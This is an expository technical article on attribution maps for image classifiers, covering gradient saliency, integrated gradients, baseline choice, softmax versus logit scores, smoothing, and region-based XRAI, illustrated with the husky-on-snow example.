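# Region-based attribution for image classifiers: from pixel saliency maps to XRAI

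## What an attribution map says about a classifier's decision

An attribution map, or saliency map, is an array of scores for how much each part of an image contributed to one output of an image classifier. Software usually shows it as a heat map over the photograph, with high scores in brighter colours. Attribution maps belong to explainable AI, which tries to make the behaviour of complex models understandable to people, and engineers use them mainly for debugging. For example, a classifier that labels ships correctly may rely on the ship or on the water around it, and engineers can't tell which from its accuracy on similar photographs.

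Early maps for deep neural networks scored each pixel separately. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed such a map with a single backward pass through the network. Pixel scores are often too scattered to read. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method that groups them into ranked regions of the image.

### Images, scores and gradients

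A computer stores a colour photograph as an array of numbers, with three for each pixel (red, green and blue), so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is 150,528 numbers. A classifier is a function that takes this array and returns one number for every class on a fixed list. The network that Simonyan and colleagues studied had 1,000 classes and was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a collection that researchers have long used to train and compare classifiers.

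The number for one class is its class score, and it comes in two forms. The last layer of the network produces a logit $z_c$ for each class $c$, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive scores $y_c$ that add up to 1:

$$y_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

Take a photograph of a husky standing on snow, and a classifier with only three classes. If the logits are 5 for "husky", 4 for "malamute" and 2 for "wolf", the softmax scores are about 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. Now suppose a small change to the photograph lifts the malamute logit to 5 and leaves the other two alone. The softmax score for "husky" drops to about 0.49, although its logit has not moved. (This will matter in a moment.)

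A gradient measures how much a score changes per small change in each pixel value. If raising one value by 0.01 raises the score by 0.002, the gradient at that point is about 0.2. There is one such entry for every number in the image, so the gradient has the same shape as the image and software can draw it as a picture. Simonyan and colleagues justify reading it as a map by approximating the class score $S_c$ near the photograph $I_0$ with a linear function:

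$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

If the model were linear, the weights $w$ would give each pixel's importance for any image, but in a deep network they do so only for images close to $I_0$. The pixels with large entries in $w$ are those where a small change affects the score most.

A gradient measures sensitivity, which is different from contribution. Kapishnikov and colleagues give the example of a photograph that contains both a cat and a dog. The gradient of the "cat" score is not zero on the dog, even though the dog is not evidence for a cat, because removing the dog would lower the "dog" score and so change the softmax score for "cat". Much of the later work on pixel maps tries to measure something closer to contribution.

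### Which score, and relative to what

An attribution map shows which parts of an image changed a classifier's score, relative to some reference. Whoever makes the map chooses both the score and the reference, and different choices can give different maps of the same photograph.

The choice between logit and softmax is less innocent than it looks. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, write out how the two gradients are related for any pixel value $x$:

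$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x} = y_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k y_k\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

The bracket holds the gradient of the class's own logit minus the average gradient of all the logits, weighted by their softmax scores. If changing a pixel raises every logit by the same amount, the two terms cancel and the softmax gradient is zero, however large the gradient of each logit is. Two networks can produce identical softmax scores around an image and still have very different logit gradients. Lerma and Lucas therefore favour softmax scores in general. They make an exception for methods that depend on the gradient at a single point, because the softmax gradient tends to vanish when the classifier is nearly certain.

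Simonyan and colleagues used logits instead. They explained, when describing a related technique that generates an image to suit a class, that a softmax score can rise simply because the other classes' scores fall. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) compares the two choices for Grad-CAM, a method that uses an inner layer of the network. A Grad-CAM map of the softmax score is a weighted sum of the differences between the target class's logit map and those of all the other classes. The softmax map therefore shows what favours "husky" over the other classes, while the logit map shows what raises the "husky" score on its own. The paper describes the choice as still under debate, and it may remain so because the two maps measure different things.

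Attributions are usually measured relative to a baseline image, a reference input that stands for the absence of anything to see. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of each input's contribution to the prediction, relative to a chosen baseline. The paper argues that people assign blame in the same way, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the suspected cause. For object recognition it uses an all-black image, and its method, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from that image to the photograph. Black is a reasonable stand-in for the absence of a husky, but it is less obviously neutral for snow, which is nearly white. An all-white baseline would have the opposite bias.

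A reader may also want to know why the classifier chose one class over another. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) separates "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and from the broader "Why dog?". Fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but have no bearing on whether the photograph shows a dog or a cat. A viewer who doesn't know which question the map addresses can easily misread highlighted fur as the answer to a different one.

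In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions of this sort. They ask researchers to report these assumptions along with the map. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Pixels and regions

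A pixel map is an attribution map in which every pixel has its own score. For the 224 by 224 photograph that means 50,176 scores, once the three colour values of each pixel have become one number. (Simonyan and colleagues took the largest of the three in magnitude.)

A region map groups the pixels and scores or ranks each group as a whole. The groups are normally segments, which are connected patches that a segmentation algorithm has cut out of the image. Small segments of similarly coloured pixels are also called superpixels. In a region map of the husky photograph, a stretch of snow might be one segment and the dog's muzzle another, and the viewer has perhaps a few dozen scores to read.

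### The husky on the snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and fitted a simple model to features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further photographs, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. It therefore classified a photograph of a husky on snow as a wolf. LIME, the explanation method they were testing, greys out superpixels and tracks the effect on the score, and for this photograph it marked the snow.

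*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is about language models, but its distinction between faithfulness and plausibility is also useful for attribution maps. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which for a map depends on how well it matches what they expect the model to use. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, defines faithfulness more strictly for images, saying that the map should identify all regions that substantially influence the output and no others.

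This classifier bases its "wolf" score on the snow, so a map that highlights the snow is faithful, though implausible to anyone who expects a wolf detector to depend on the wolf. A map that highlighted the dog's ears and muzzle would be plausible but unfaithful, and it would do more harm because an engineer who saw it might deploy the classifier.

The evidence that the snow map is the faithful one comes from outside the map, from how Ribeiro and colleagues chose the training photographs and how the model classified the 60 others. With an ordinary classifier, nobody has that knowledge in advance, and they can't get it by studying the map more closely. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by eye at all, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. They extend the argument to human labels. An annotator's outline of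 the animal shows what the model ought to use, so comparing a map with it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

A map can help people make better decisions even if it misrepresents how the classifier made its own. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heat map highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People could use these maps to tell when to trust the classifier, but none of the maps would show what it based its answers on. The example is hypothetical, but any correlation between how sensible a map looks and how often the classifier is right would have a milder version of the same effect.

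Plausibility also varies with the viewer. The subjects in the husky experiment were 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing any explanation, 12 mentioned snow or background as something the model might be using, and afterwards 25 did. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3. This is good evidence that a map can help people who know what a spurious correlation is to notice a fault. But the sample was small, and the experiment did not include an unfaithful map, so it did not test whether the students would have caught one.

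The 2016 classifier was deliberately made flawed, but researchers have since found similar problems in models that were not. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) examined how a ResNet50, a widely used image network, separates Siberian huskies from Alaskan malamutes. Grass and the tops of human heads were among the features that mattered. Pasting a person into the corner of sixty photographs lowered the average score for "Siberian husky" from 0.377 to 0.265, level with "Alaskan malamute", whereas pasting in a blank patch lowered it only to 0.342. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, can identify a water ouzel from the surrounding water. It can also mistake a jaguar for a cheetah while relying on the animal itself, so whether an answer is right is little guide to which part of the image the model used.

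Surprising evidence is not always bad evidence. In examples from *GLIMPSE* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about images, a model reached the correct answer from the surface and lines of a sports court, whereas people had looked at the players. Snow, however, is a poor sign of a wolf because huskies stand on snow too. An implausible map is a reason to ask whether the model's evidence reliably indicates the right answer. It may equally be a reason to doubt the map, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that no empirical test they could think of reliably distinguished a fault in the model from a fault in the attribution method.

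Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it is always possible to find an input on which the two differ. In practice, a map needs to be faithful enough for its intended use on the kind of image being explained.

### What a single map leaves open

Even a perfectly faithful attribution map explains only one score for one photograph. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI*, the documentation for a commercial service that offers both integrated gradients and XRAI, warns that a single attribution may not reflect the model's overall behaviour. It recommends combining attributions over a whole dataset to understand that behaviour. Attributions show which patterns the model found in its training data, but not whether those patterns hold in the world. They are not enough on their own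 to establish whether a model is fair, unbiased or of sound quality.

Kapishnikov and colleagues list inspection for fairness problems among the uses of saliency methods. A map can help by raising suspicion about one decision, but a finding of unfairness requires a comparison across many people. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* adds that attributions do not always show whether a problem comes from the model or from its training data. In the husky case, the problem was the choice of the 20 training photographs, which no map of a single image could show.

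A map also doesn't show how the model uses a region. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two maps of one dog photograph, for the classes "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", that look essentially the same. Rudin objects to the custom of showing maps only for the correct class, since that hides such cases. The objection is fair, and a simple precaution is to compute the map for a second, absurd class as well. Some maps do depend on the class. In the cat-and-dog photograph used by Kapishnikov and colleagues, integrated gradients for "cat" have a positive sum over the cat and a negative one over the dog.

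Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their own method, which does not address interactions between inputs. If snow counted towards "wolf" only in combination with grey fur, both might score highly, but the map would not show that they worked together. Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading attributions as causal effects, because most methods compute associations relative to a reference, and inferring what an intervention would do requires further assumptions.

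Finally, a heat map shows which regions influenced a prediction, but it is easy to mistake for a detector's output. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) applied XRAI to a model that predicts whether an element on a phone screen looks tappable. A bright region in one of these maps influenced the prediction for a particular button, but need not be tappable itself. The paper also cautions that XRAI values are specific to one input, so a region with a value of 0.4 on one screen is not twice as important as one with 0.2 on another.

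### The order of work

To explain why the classifier labeled the husky on snow a "wolf", an analyst first chooses a score to attribute, such as the softmax score for "wolf". The analyst then picks a baseline image and computes an attribution for every pixel. A segmentation algorithm divides the photograph into patches, and the pixel attributions inside each patch determine its rank. If the snow ranks first, the analyst can hypothesize that the snow in this photograph influenced this classifier's "wolf" score, and test that by altering the snow and measuring the change in the score.

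## Computing a pixel map with gradients

Most pixel maps start from the gradient of a class score, and the simplest map is the gradient itself. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, and integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient over a series of images between a baseline image and the photograph. XRAI builds its regions from IG, which leaves several choices to the analyst.

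### The gradient at the photograph

For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, Simonyan and colleagues take the largest gradient among the three colour channels $k$, ignoring its sign:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}}\right|$$

The gradient's sign doesn't matter because the map ranks pixels by how little they need to change to raise or lower the score. The formula also doesn't include the pixel's brightness.

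It does enter gradient × input. Sundararajan and colleagues relate this method to a habit from linear models, where people debug a prediction by multiplying each coefficient by the value of its feature. In a linear model that product is exactly what the feature adds to the score. For a deep network $F$, the gradient stands in for the coefficient:

$$A_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

Both methods look only at the photograph itself, and they fail when the score has stopped responding there. If a classifier is already certain that it has a husky, making the muzzle slightly more husky-like barely changes the score, so the gradient on the muzzle can be close to zero even though the classifier depends on it. This is called saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has one input:

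$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so the output rises in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output changes from 0 to 1, and only $x$ could have caused the change. But the function is flat at 2, so the gradient is 0, and gradient × input is 2 × 0 = 0.

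Real classifiers saturate too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) tracked the output of the image classifier Inception V4 while fading photographs in from black. The output for the correct class rose early, then flattened, and was hardly changing by full brightness.

### Integrated gradients

IG collects gradients along the whole way from the baseline image $x'$ to the photograph $x$:

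$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The integral is the average gradient along a straight line between the two images. With a black baseline, the images on that line are darkened copies of the photograph. In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. The distance from the baseline is 2, so IG gives $x$ an attribution of 0.5 × 2 = 1, the whole change in the output.

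That agreement holds in general. By the chain rule, the speed at which $F$ changes along the path is the sum of every $(x_i - x'_i)$ times its gradient. Adding up that speed over the path gives the total change:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The attributions add up to the difference between the classifier's scores for the photograph and the black image, a property called completeness. If the "wolf" score is 0.90 for the photograph and 0.01 for the black image, the attributions add up to 0.89.

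Sundararajan and colleagues derived IG from a list of such requirements, or axioms. Sensitivity requires that if the input and baseline differ in a single feature and give different predictions, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient violates this axiom in the example above. Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if their internal structure differs. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores back through the network using finite differences instead of gradients, violate this second axiom.

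Other paths from baseline to input also satisfy these axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it treats two inputs alike whenever they play the same role in the function and have the same values. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) cite counterexamples to some of the original claims that IG is unique, and give four corrected sets of axioms that single out IG within a class of methods.

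Choosing an attribution method still takes some judgment, even with axioms. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, where the first rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3. IG gives all the credit to the first input because it is smaller all along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which inputs could be switched on, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results somewhat subjective.

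Completeness also does not determine how the total is divided among pixels. Kapishnikov and colleagues tested this with artificial functions of two pixels, each with a sharp peak of 1 where both pixels equal 127 and random values of at most 0.5 at the other grid points. At the peak, both pixels matter equally, and the plain gradient is zero for both. IG's two attributions always had the correct sum, but in some runs one pixel received zero because the path from the baseline passed through values unrelated to the peak. A single pixel's IG score is therefore weak evidence of its importance. XRAI relies on the sum over a region, which is more robust.

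### Colour channels and signs

IG produces three numbers per pixel, one for each colour channel, which must be reduced to one to make a map. Suppose a pixel has attributions of +0.3 for red, −0.2 for green and −0.1 for blue. Simonyan and colleagues' rule of taking the largest magnitude would give 0.3. In PAIR's *Saliency Library*, the Google research group's code for XRAI and related methods, the greyscale display adds up the absolute values, which gives 0.6. The library's diverging display adds up the signed values to get 0, and this is the only one of the three methods that preserves completeness.

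Both displays also clip the scores at a chosen percentile so that a few extreme pixels don't use up the whole colour scale. The choice of percentile can make identical attributions look quite different.

The sign of an attribution can carry information that is lost when taking absolute values. For example, in a network that grades diabetic eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues found negative attributions inside the lesions and positive ones around their rims, and concluded that the network focuses on the boundary.

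A positive attribution means that moving the pixel from its baseline value to its actual value raised the score, on average along the path. This move brightens the pixel if the baseline is black and darkens it if the baseline is white. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) note in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* that attribution signs are commonly discarded, but object that medicine needs them. If the feature is the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region, a doctor wants to know whether a larger volume suggests health or disease.

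For plain gradients, absolute values seem to be the better choice. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which plants known triggers in models, found that gradient methods consistently depended on taking absolute values. The benchmark kept the signs for Integrated Gradients (IG) to preserve the axioms that IG satisfies.

### Which score and which class

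The case for using softmax scores is stronger for IG than for the plain gradient. Even if the softmax gradient has vanished at the photograph, IG also includes gradients from earlier on the path, where no class dominates yet. Lerma and Lucas also favor softmax scores because the training loss depends on the input only through the correct class's softmax score, whereas with logits one would need the gradients of all the logits.

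They also argue that using logits makes IG depend on how the network is built, since networks with identical softmax scores can have different logit gradients. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an attack based on this. The attack adds the same term to every logit, and that term depends on the activity in one corner of the last pooling layer. The classifier's softmax outputs and the Grad-CAM maps of the softmax score don't change, but the Grad-CAM maps of the logit are badly distorted.

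The evidence on whether to use logits or softmax scores is mixed. In the backdoor benchmark, methods that integrate gradients did better on logits. But the logit of a black image need not be near zero, so the attributions add up to the difference between the input's logit and the black image's, and can't be read as shares of the score. Kapishnikov and colleagues use softmax scores for XRAI.

Software usually explains the class with the highest score, but for a husky misclassified as a wolf, an engineer will want maps for both classes. Softmax scores add up to 1 for every image on the path, so each pixel's attributions sum to 0 across all classes. If the classifier has only two classes, the "husky" map is the exact negative of the "wolf" map. The two look identical when shown in absolute values, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that the method ignores the class. Logit maps don't have this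 constraint. Because IG is linear, subtracting the "husky" logit map from the "wolf" one gives the map of the difference between the two logits, which shows how much each pixel raised or lowered the "wolf" logit relative to the "husky" one.

### The number of steps

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

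With one step and an all-zero baseline, this is just gradient × input, as *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) points out. In the one-input example, where the right answer is 1, one step gives 0, five steps give 0.8, 25 give 0.96 and 101 give 0.99.

We don't know the correct attribution for each pixel in a real network, but we know from completeness what the attributions should add up to. If the attributions for the "wolf" score add up to 0.80 when they should come to 0.89, the error is about 10%, and more steps are needed. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. For XRAI, Google Cloud recommends starting at 50 steps and increasing the number until the error is acceptable. Its interface accepts at most 100, which is fewer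 than some networks needed in the 2017 work.

A small error is necessary but doesn't prove the map is accurate, because errors at different pixels can cancel in the total. Passing the check also doesn't show that the baseline is good, since completeness holds for any baseline.

Each step of integrated gradients (IG) adds computing time. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested eight networks and measured an average of 480 milliseconds per image for IG, compared with 22 for gradient × input. Using a second baseline doubles the time IG takes.

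### The baseline

The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is 0 when a pixel has the same colour as the baseline, so IG gives that pixel an attribution of 0 whatever the gradients are. Kapishnikov and colleagues show this with a photograph of a black beetle. With a black baseline, the map leaves out the middle of the beetle and marks bright pixels in the background.

In the husky photograph, the same bias favours the snow, which has nearly the largest possible factor, over the dog's black nose, where the factor is close to zero. A map that marks the snow might therefore reflect the classifier's reliance on snow or the choice of baseline.

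XRAI fixes this by computing IG twice, once from a black baseline image and once from a white one, and combining the results. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a pixel of value 0.1 is 0.1 away from black and 0.9 away from white, so its total weight is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. The total is also 1 for every other pixel value. With both baselines, the beetle's map includes both dark and bright pixels.

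The table gives the size of the factor for three pixels of the husky photograph, with illustrative values.

| Baseline | Snow (0.95) | Grey fur (0.50) | Black nose (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| White | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Black and white together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mid-grey | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Farthest possible value | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Random noise, on average | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

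However, equal weights don't guarantee equal treatment. The two differences for the grey fur are +0.5 and −0.5, so its two attributions would cancel if the average gradient were the same on both paths. A blind spot is therefore still possible with the pair, though no longer certain.

A black baseline also needs care in code, because many networks take images with the average colour of the training set subtracted, and for them an array of zeros is a greyish image. Gradient × input has an implicit baseline of zero, so on such a network it assigns zero attribution to pixels of that average colour rather than to black pixels.

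Random noise is an alternative that favours no colour, but a single noise image can match some pixels by chance and give them zero attribution. Averaging over many noise images reduces this problem, although mid-grey pixels still get about half the weight of very dark or bright ones, as the table shows. Kapishnikov and colleagues also object that the map changes from run to run and that the random weights can introduce patterns of their own.

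A blurred copy of the photograph comes closer to what people mean by missing information, and Google Cloud offers it as an option for XRAI. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* argues that this baseline favours fine detail, because blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours. An even stretch of snow would get little attribution except at its edges, so this is a poor baseline for testing whether a wolf classifier depends on snow. The same article considers giving every pixel the value farthest from its own. That avoids overlooking pixels because they match the baseline, but the result is close to a negative of the photograph and still contains much of its information.

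Expected gradients averages IG over baselines drawn from the training photographs. No colour automatically gets zero attribution, but the sum converges more slowly because it covers many baselines as well as many points on each path. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) argues that some baselines are more useful than others and proposes weighting them accordingly instead of equally. A baseline from the same class as the input can also hide what distinguishes that class. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) therefore takes its baselines for tumour slides from slides without tumours.

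Researchers also disagree about what makes a baseline neutral. Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline image that has a class score near zero and contains no signal. They require both because an imperceptibly altered photograph of a microscope can have a score of zero for "elephant", and the attributions would then include traces of the alteration. Morasso and colleagues want a baseline on the classifier's decision boundary, where it prefers no class. The two ideas can agree when there are a thousand classes, since an undecided classifier gives each about 0.001, but not when there are two, since it then gives each 0.5. Morasso and colleagues tested their proposal only on synthetic data, so it is hard to know how it would work on photographs.

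With nearly all of these baselines, the path passes through images unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph at a tenth of its brightness or a blend of two photographs. Sarpong and Commey warn that the network is extrapolating on such images and that training has not constrained its gradients there. A blurred baseline may keep the path closer to ordinary images, but it brings back the bias towards detail.

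*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reached no conclusion about which baseline is best, and later work hasn't settled the question. The choice has large effects. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), IG's score on one test of map quality nearly doubled when a blurred baseline replaced a black one. Many researchers still use plain black, including in *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026). For photographs in which very dark or very bright areas may matter, the black and white pair is a sensible default. Repeating the computation with a different kind of baseline takes little extra work and shows which parts of the map depend on that choice.

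### Vision transformers

Simonyan, Sundararajan, Kapishnikov and their colleagues all worked with convolutional networks, which process an image in small overlapping neighbourhoods. Many current classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and use attention to mix information between them. The network computes the attention weights separately for each image.

The arithmetic is unchanged because IG needs only a network with gradients. Completeness still holds, the completeness error still shows when there are too few steps, and a black baseline still gives black pixels zero attribution. The reasoning about logits and softmax also applies, because it concerns only the last layer.

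Nishankar and colleagues tested the quality of the maps by checking how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the labelled object. IG scored 92% on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but only 64% on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, where a random point would score about 61%. Between the same two models, the score for the plain gradient fell from 82% to 65%, and for gradient × input from 86% to 64%. These figures measure agreement with a human label, so they bear more on plausibility than on faithfulness. Still, a map is of little use to a reader if its peak is hardly better placed than a random point.

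IG's instability under small changes to the input rose less between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 than that of the other gradient methods. Nishankar and colleagues found that it rose from 0.89 to 1.11 for IG, from 0.91 to 3.29 for gradient × input, and from 0.77 to 2.69 for the plain gradient. Results also varied among transformers. On MobileViT, a hybrid with convolutional layers, IG's peak was in the box 90% of the time. *HiLRP* (2026) compared 14 methods on 10 architectures and found no earlier method that was reliable on every family of vision transformers.

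Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, trace part of the trouble to the gradient itself. A transformer layer multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input. With single numbers in place of matrices, the layer is $f(x) = a(x)\,x$, and the product rule gives

$$f'(x) = a(x) + a'(x)\,x$$

The term $a(x)$ is what the layer does to this input. The other term describes how the layer's weights would shift if the input changed slightly, and it can be large and erratic. In a ReLU unit, $a(x)$ is 0 or 1 and stays constant under small changes to the input, so the second term is zero. This may help explain why gradients behave better in the older networks.

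DAVE drops the second term and averages the rest over slightly rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the image to remove a grid pattern that the patches leave in the map. It then multiplies the result by the input. On ViT-B/16, it scored 60% on a test of whether the map's peak falls on the right object, compared with 40% for IG and 33% for gradient × input.

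## Why pixel maps are noisy and what smoothing achieves

Pixel maps of convolutional networks are noisy too, with bright specks scattered over the background as well as the object. This noise has at least four causes. First, the gradient can differ sharply between two nearly identical images. Second, the IG path runs mostly through images where the score is flat. Third, the path collects gradients at images far from the photograph, and these gradients have little to do with the photograph itself. Fourth, the score for one class also depends on objects of other classes.

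### A small ripple with a steep gradient

A function can be almost a straight line and still have a wild gradient. Take

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 10\cos(1000x)$$

The ripple never moves the output by more than 0.01, but the gradient swings from −9 to 11 and back every 0.006 units of $x$. A map made from the gradient at one point could show a strong positive influence, a strong negative one or none.

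Averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 solves this. The noise spans several ripples and multiplies the ripple's share of the gradient by $e^{-50}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, which leaves a gradient of 1. A standard deviation of 0.001 is too narrow because it multiplies the ripple's share by only 0.61, so the gradient still swings between about −5 and 7.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found similar fluctuations in a real classifier. They added noise too faint for a person to see and tracked one pixel's gradient as the photograph gradually changed into the noisy copy. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the pixel's gradient changed substantially, even relative to the largest gradient in the image. Ordinary training gives no reason to expect smoother gradients, and the slope of a ReLU unit jumps when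 its input crosses zero.

IG averages gradients, but only along one line, which may not be enough. Suppose there are two pixels and only the first matters, apart from a ripple:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01\sin\big(1000(x_1 - x_2)\big)$$

On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two pixels are always equal, so the cosine in the gradient stays at 1. The gradient is therefore constant, at 11 for the first pixel and −10 for the second, and IG gives them attributions of 11 and −10. These add up to 1, as completeness requires, but changing the second pixel alone changes the output by at most 0.02. Taking more steps doesn't help, because the integral is already exact.

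### The flat part of the path

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem in image networks in *Guided Integrated Gradients*. Only the part of the gradient that points along the path changes the score, and they found that the full gradient was about ten times larger than that part. The gradients at different points on the path resembled each other, so the parts that didn't point along the path accumulated instead of cancelling out as randomly directed ones would.

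The noise in integrated gradients (IG) maps is worst where the score has stopped rising along the path from the baseline to the image. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) split the path where the logit had completed 90% of its rise, and computed the attributions from each part separately for 2,500 ImageNet photographs. In Inception-v3, the split came on average 28% of the way along the path. The attributions from the flat part add up to only 10% of the total by construction, but their overall magnitude was 2.5 times that of the attributions from the rising part. Most of them were positive and negative values that cancelled in the sum but remained visible in the map. The full map resembled the flat part (cosine similarity 0.88) more than the rising part (0.63).

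IG includes the gradients from before the score levels off, but the saturated gradients after that point can outweigh them. Miglani and colleagues propose Split IG, which uses only the part of the path where the score rises. They measured the gap between Inception-v3's score after removing the lowest-ranked pixels and its score after removing the highest-ranked ones. Split IG increased this gap from 0.249 to 0.284, a moderate gain. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also concentrates on the rising part of the path, and gives an example in which the gradient 2% of the way from the baseline produced an excellent map on its own.

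Using softmax scores can reduce this kind of noise. Miglani and colleagues show that softmax multiplies the gradient of the class's own logit by $y_c(1 - y_c)$, which is about 0.01 when the class's score is 0.99. If the score levels off at 0.5, however, the factor is 0.25 and much more of the noise remains.

### Two pixels that matter equally

The XRAI paper states a minimum requirement for attribution methods, called Perturbation-ε. Suppose setting pixel $x_i$ to 0 while leaving the others alone changes the output by $\Delta y$. The pixel's attribution must then satisfy

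$$\mathrm{attr}(x_i) \ge \varepsilon\,\Delta y$$

for a chosen $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. With a small $\varepsilon$, this only rules out giving next to nothing to a pixel whose removal matters.

IG violates this requirement on some of the two-pixel functions that Kapishnikov and colleagues built. These functions reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels equal 127. Setting either pixel to 0 cuts the score by about half or more, yet IG can give one of the pixels an attribution of zero.

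For example, suppose the final climb to the peak adds 0.4 to the attribution of each of two pixels. Before that, the path crosses random hills and valleys, which might add −0.4 to the first pixel's attribution and 0.5 to the second's. The totals are then 0 and 0.9, although the pixels are equally necessary at the peak. With other hills, they might be 0.7 and 0.2. Both pairs sum to 0.9 because completeness requires the attributions to sum to the peak's score minus the baseline's, here 1 − 0.1.

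A defender of IG could reply that an attribution relative to black should depend on what happens between black and the photograph. Kapishnikov and colleagues expect it to depend more on the network's behaviour near the photograph, since distant hills in the network's output may only reflect how its weights were initialised. Their case is strong when IG gives zero to a pixel whose removal flips the prediction. A single pixel rarely has that much influence in a real photograph, so the simulation is more useful for explaining why neighbouring pixels get such different scores.

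*IG2* (2024) describes an even simpler failure. If the output is the larger of two inputs, and one input is smaller all along the straight path, IG gives that input zero attribution. The paper replaces both the baseline and the path, which gives the smaller input a non-zero attribution.

### Competing classes and edges

In Kapishnikov and colleagues' description of the photograph of a cat and a dog, adding the cat to an empty image raises the "cat" score from near 0 to 1.0, and then adding the dog lowers it to 0.6. The dog's attributions should therefore add up to −0.4. But the plain gradient highlights both animals whichever class is chosen. It can highlight any high-contrast area that affects any class, so the map looks like the output of an edge detector.

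Smilkov and colleagues point out that multiplying a gradient by the pixel values can also copy a black-and-white edge from the photograph into the map, even if the gradient has no edge there.

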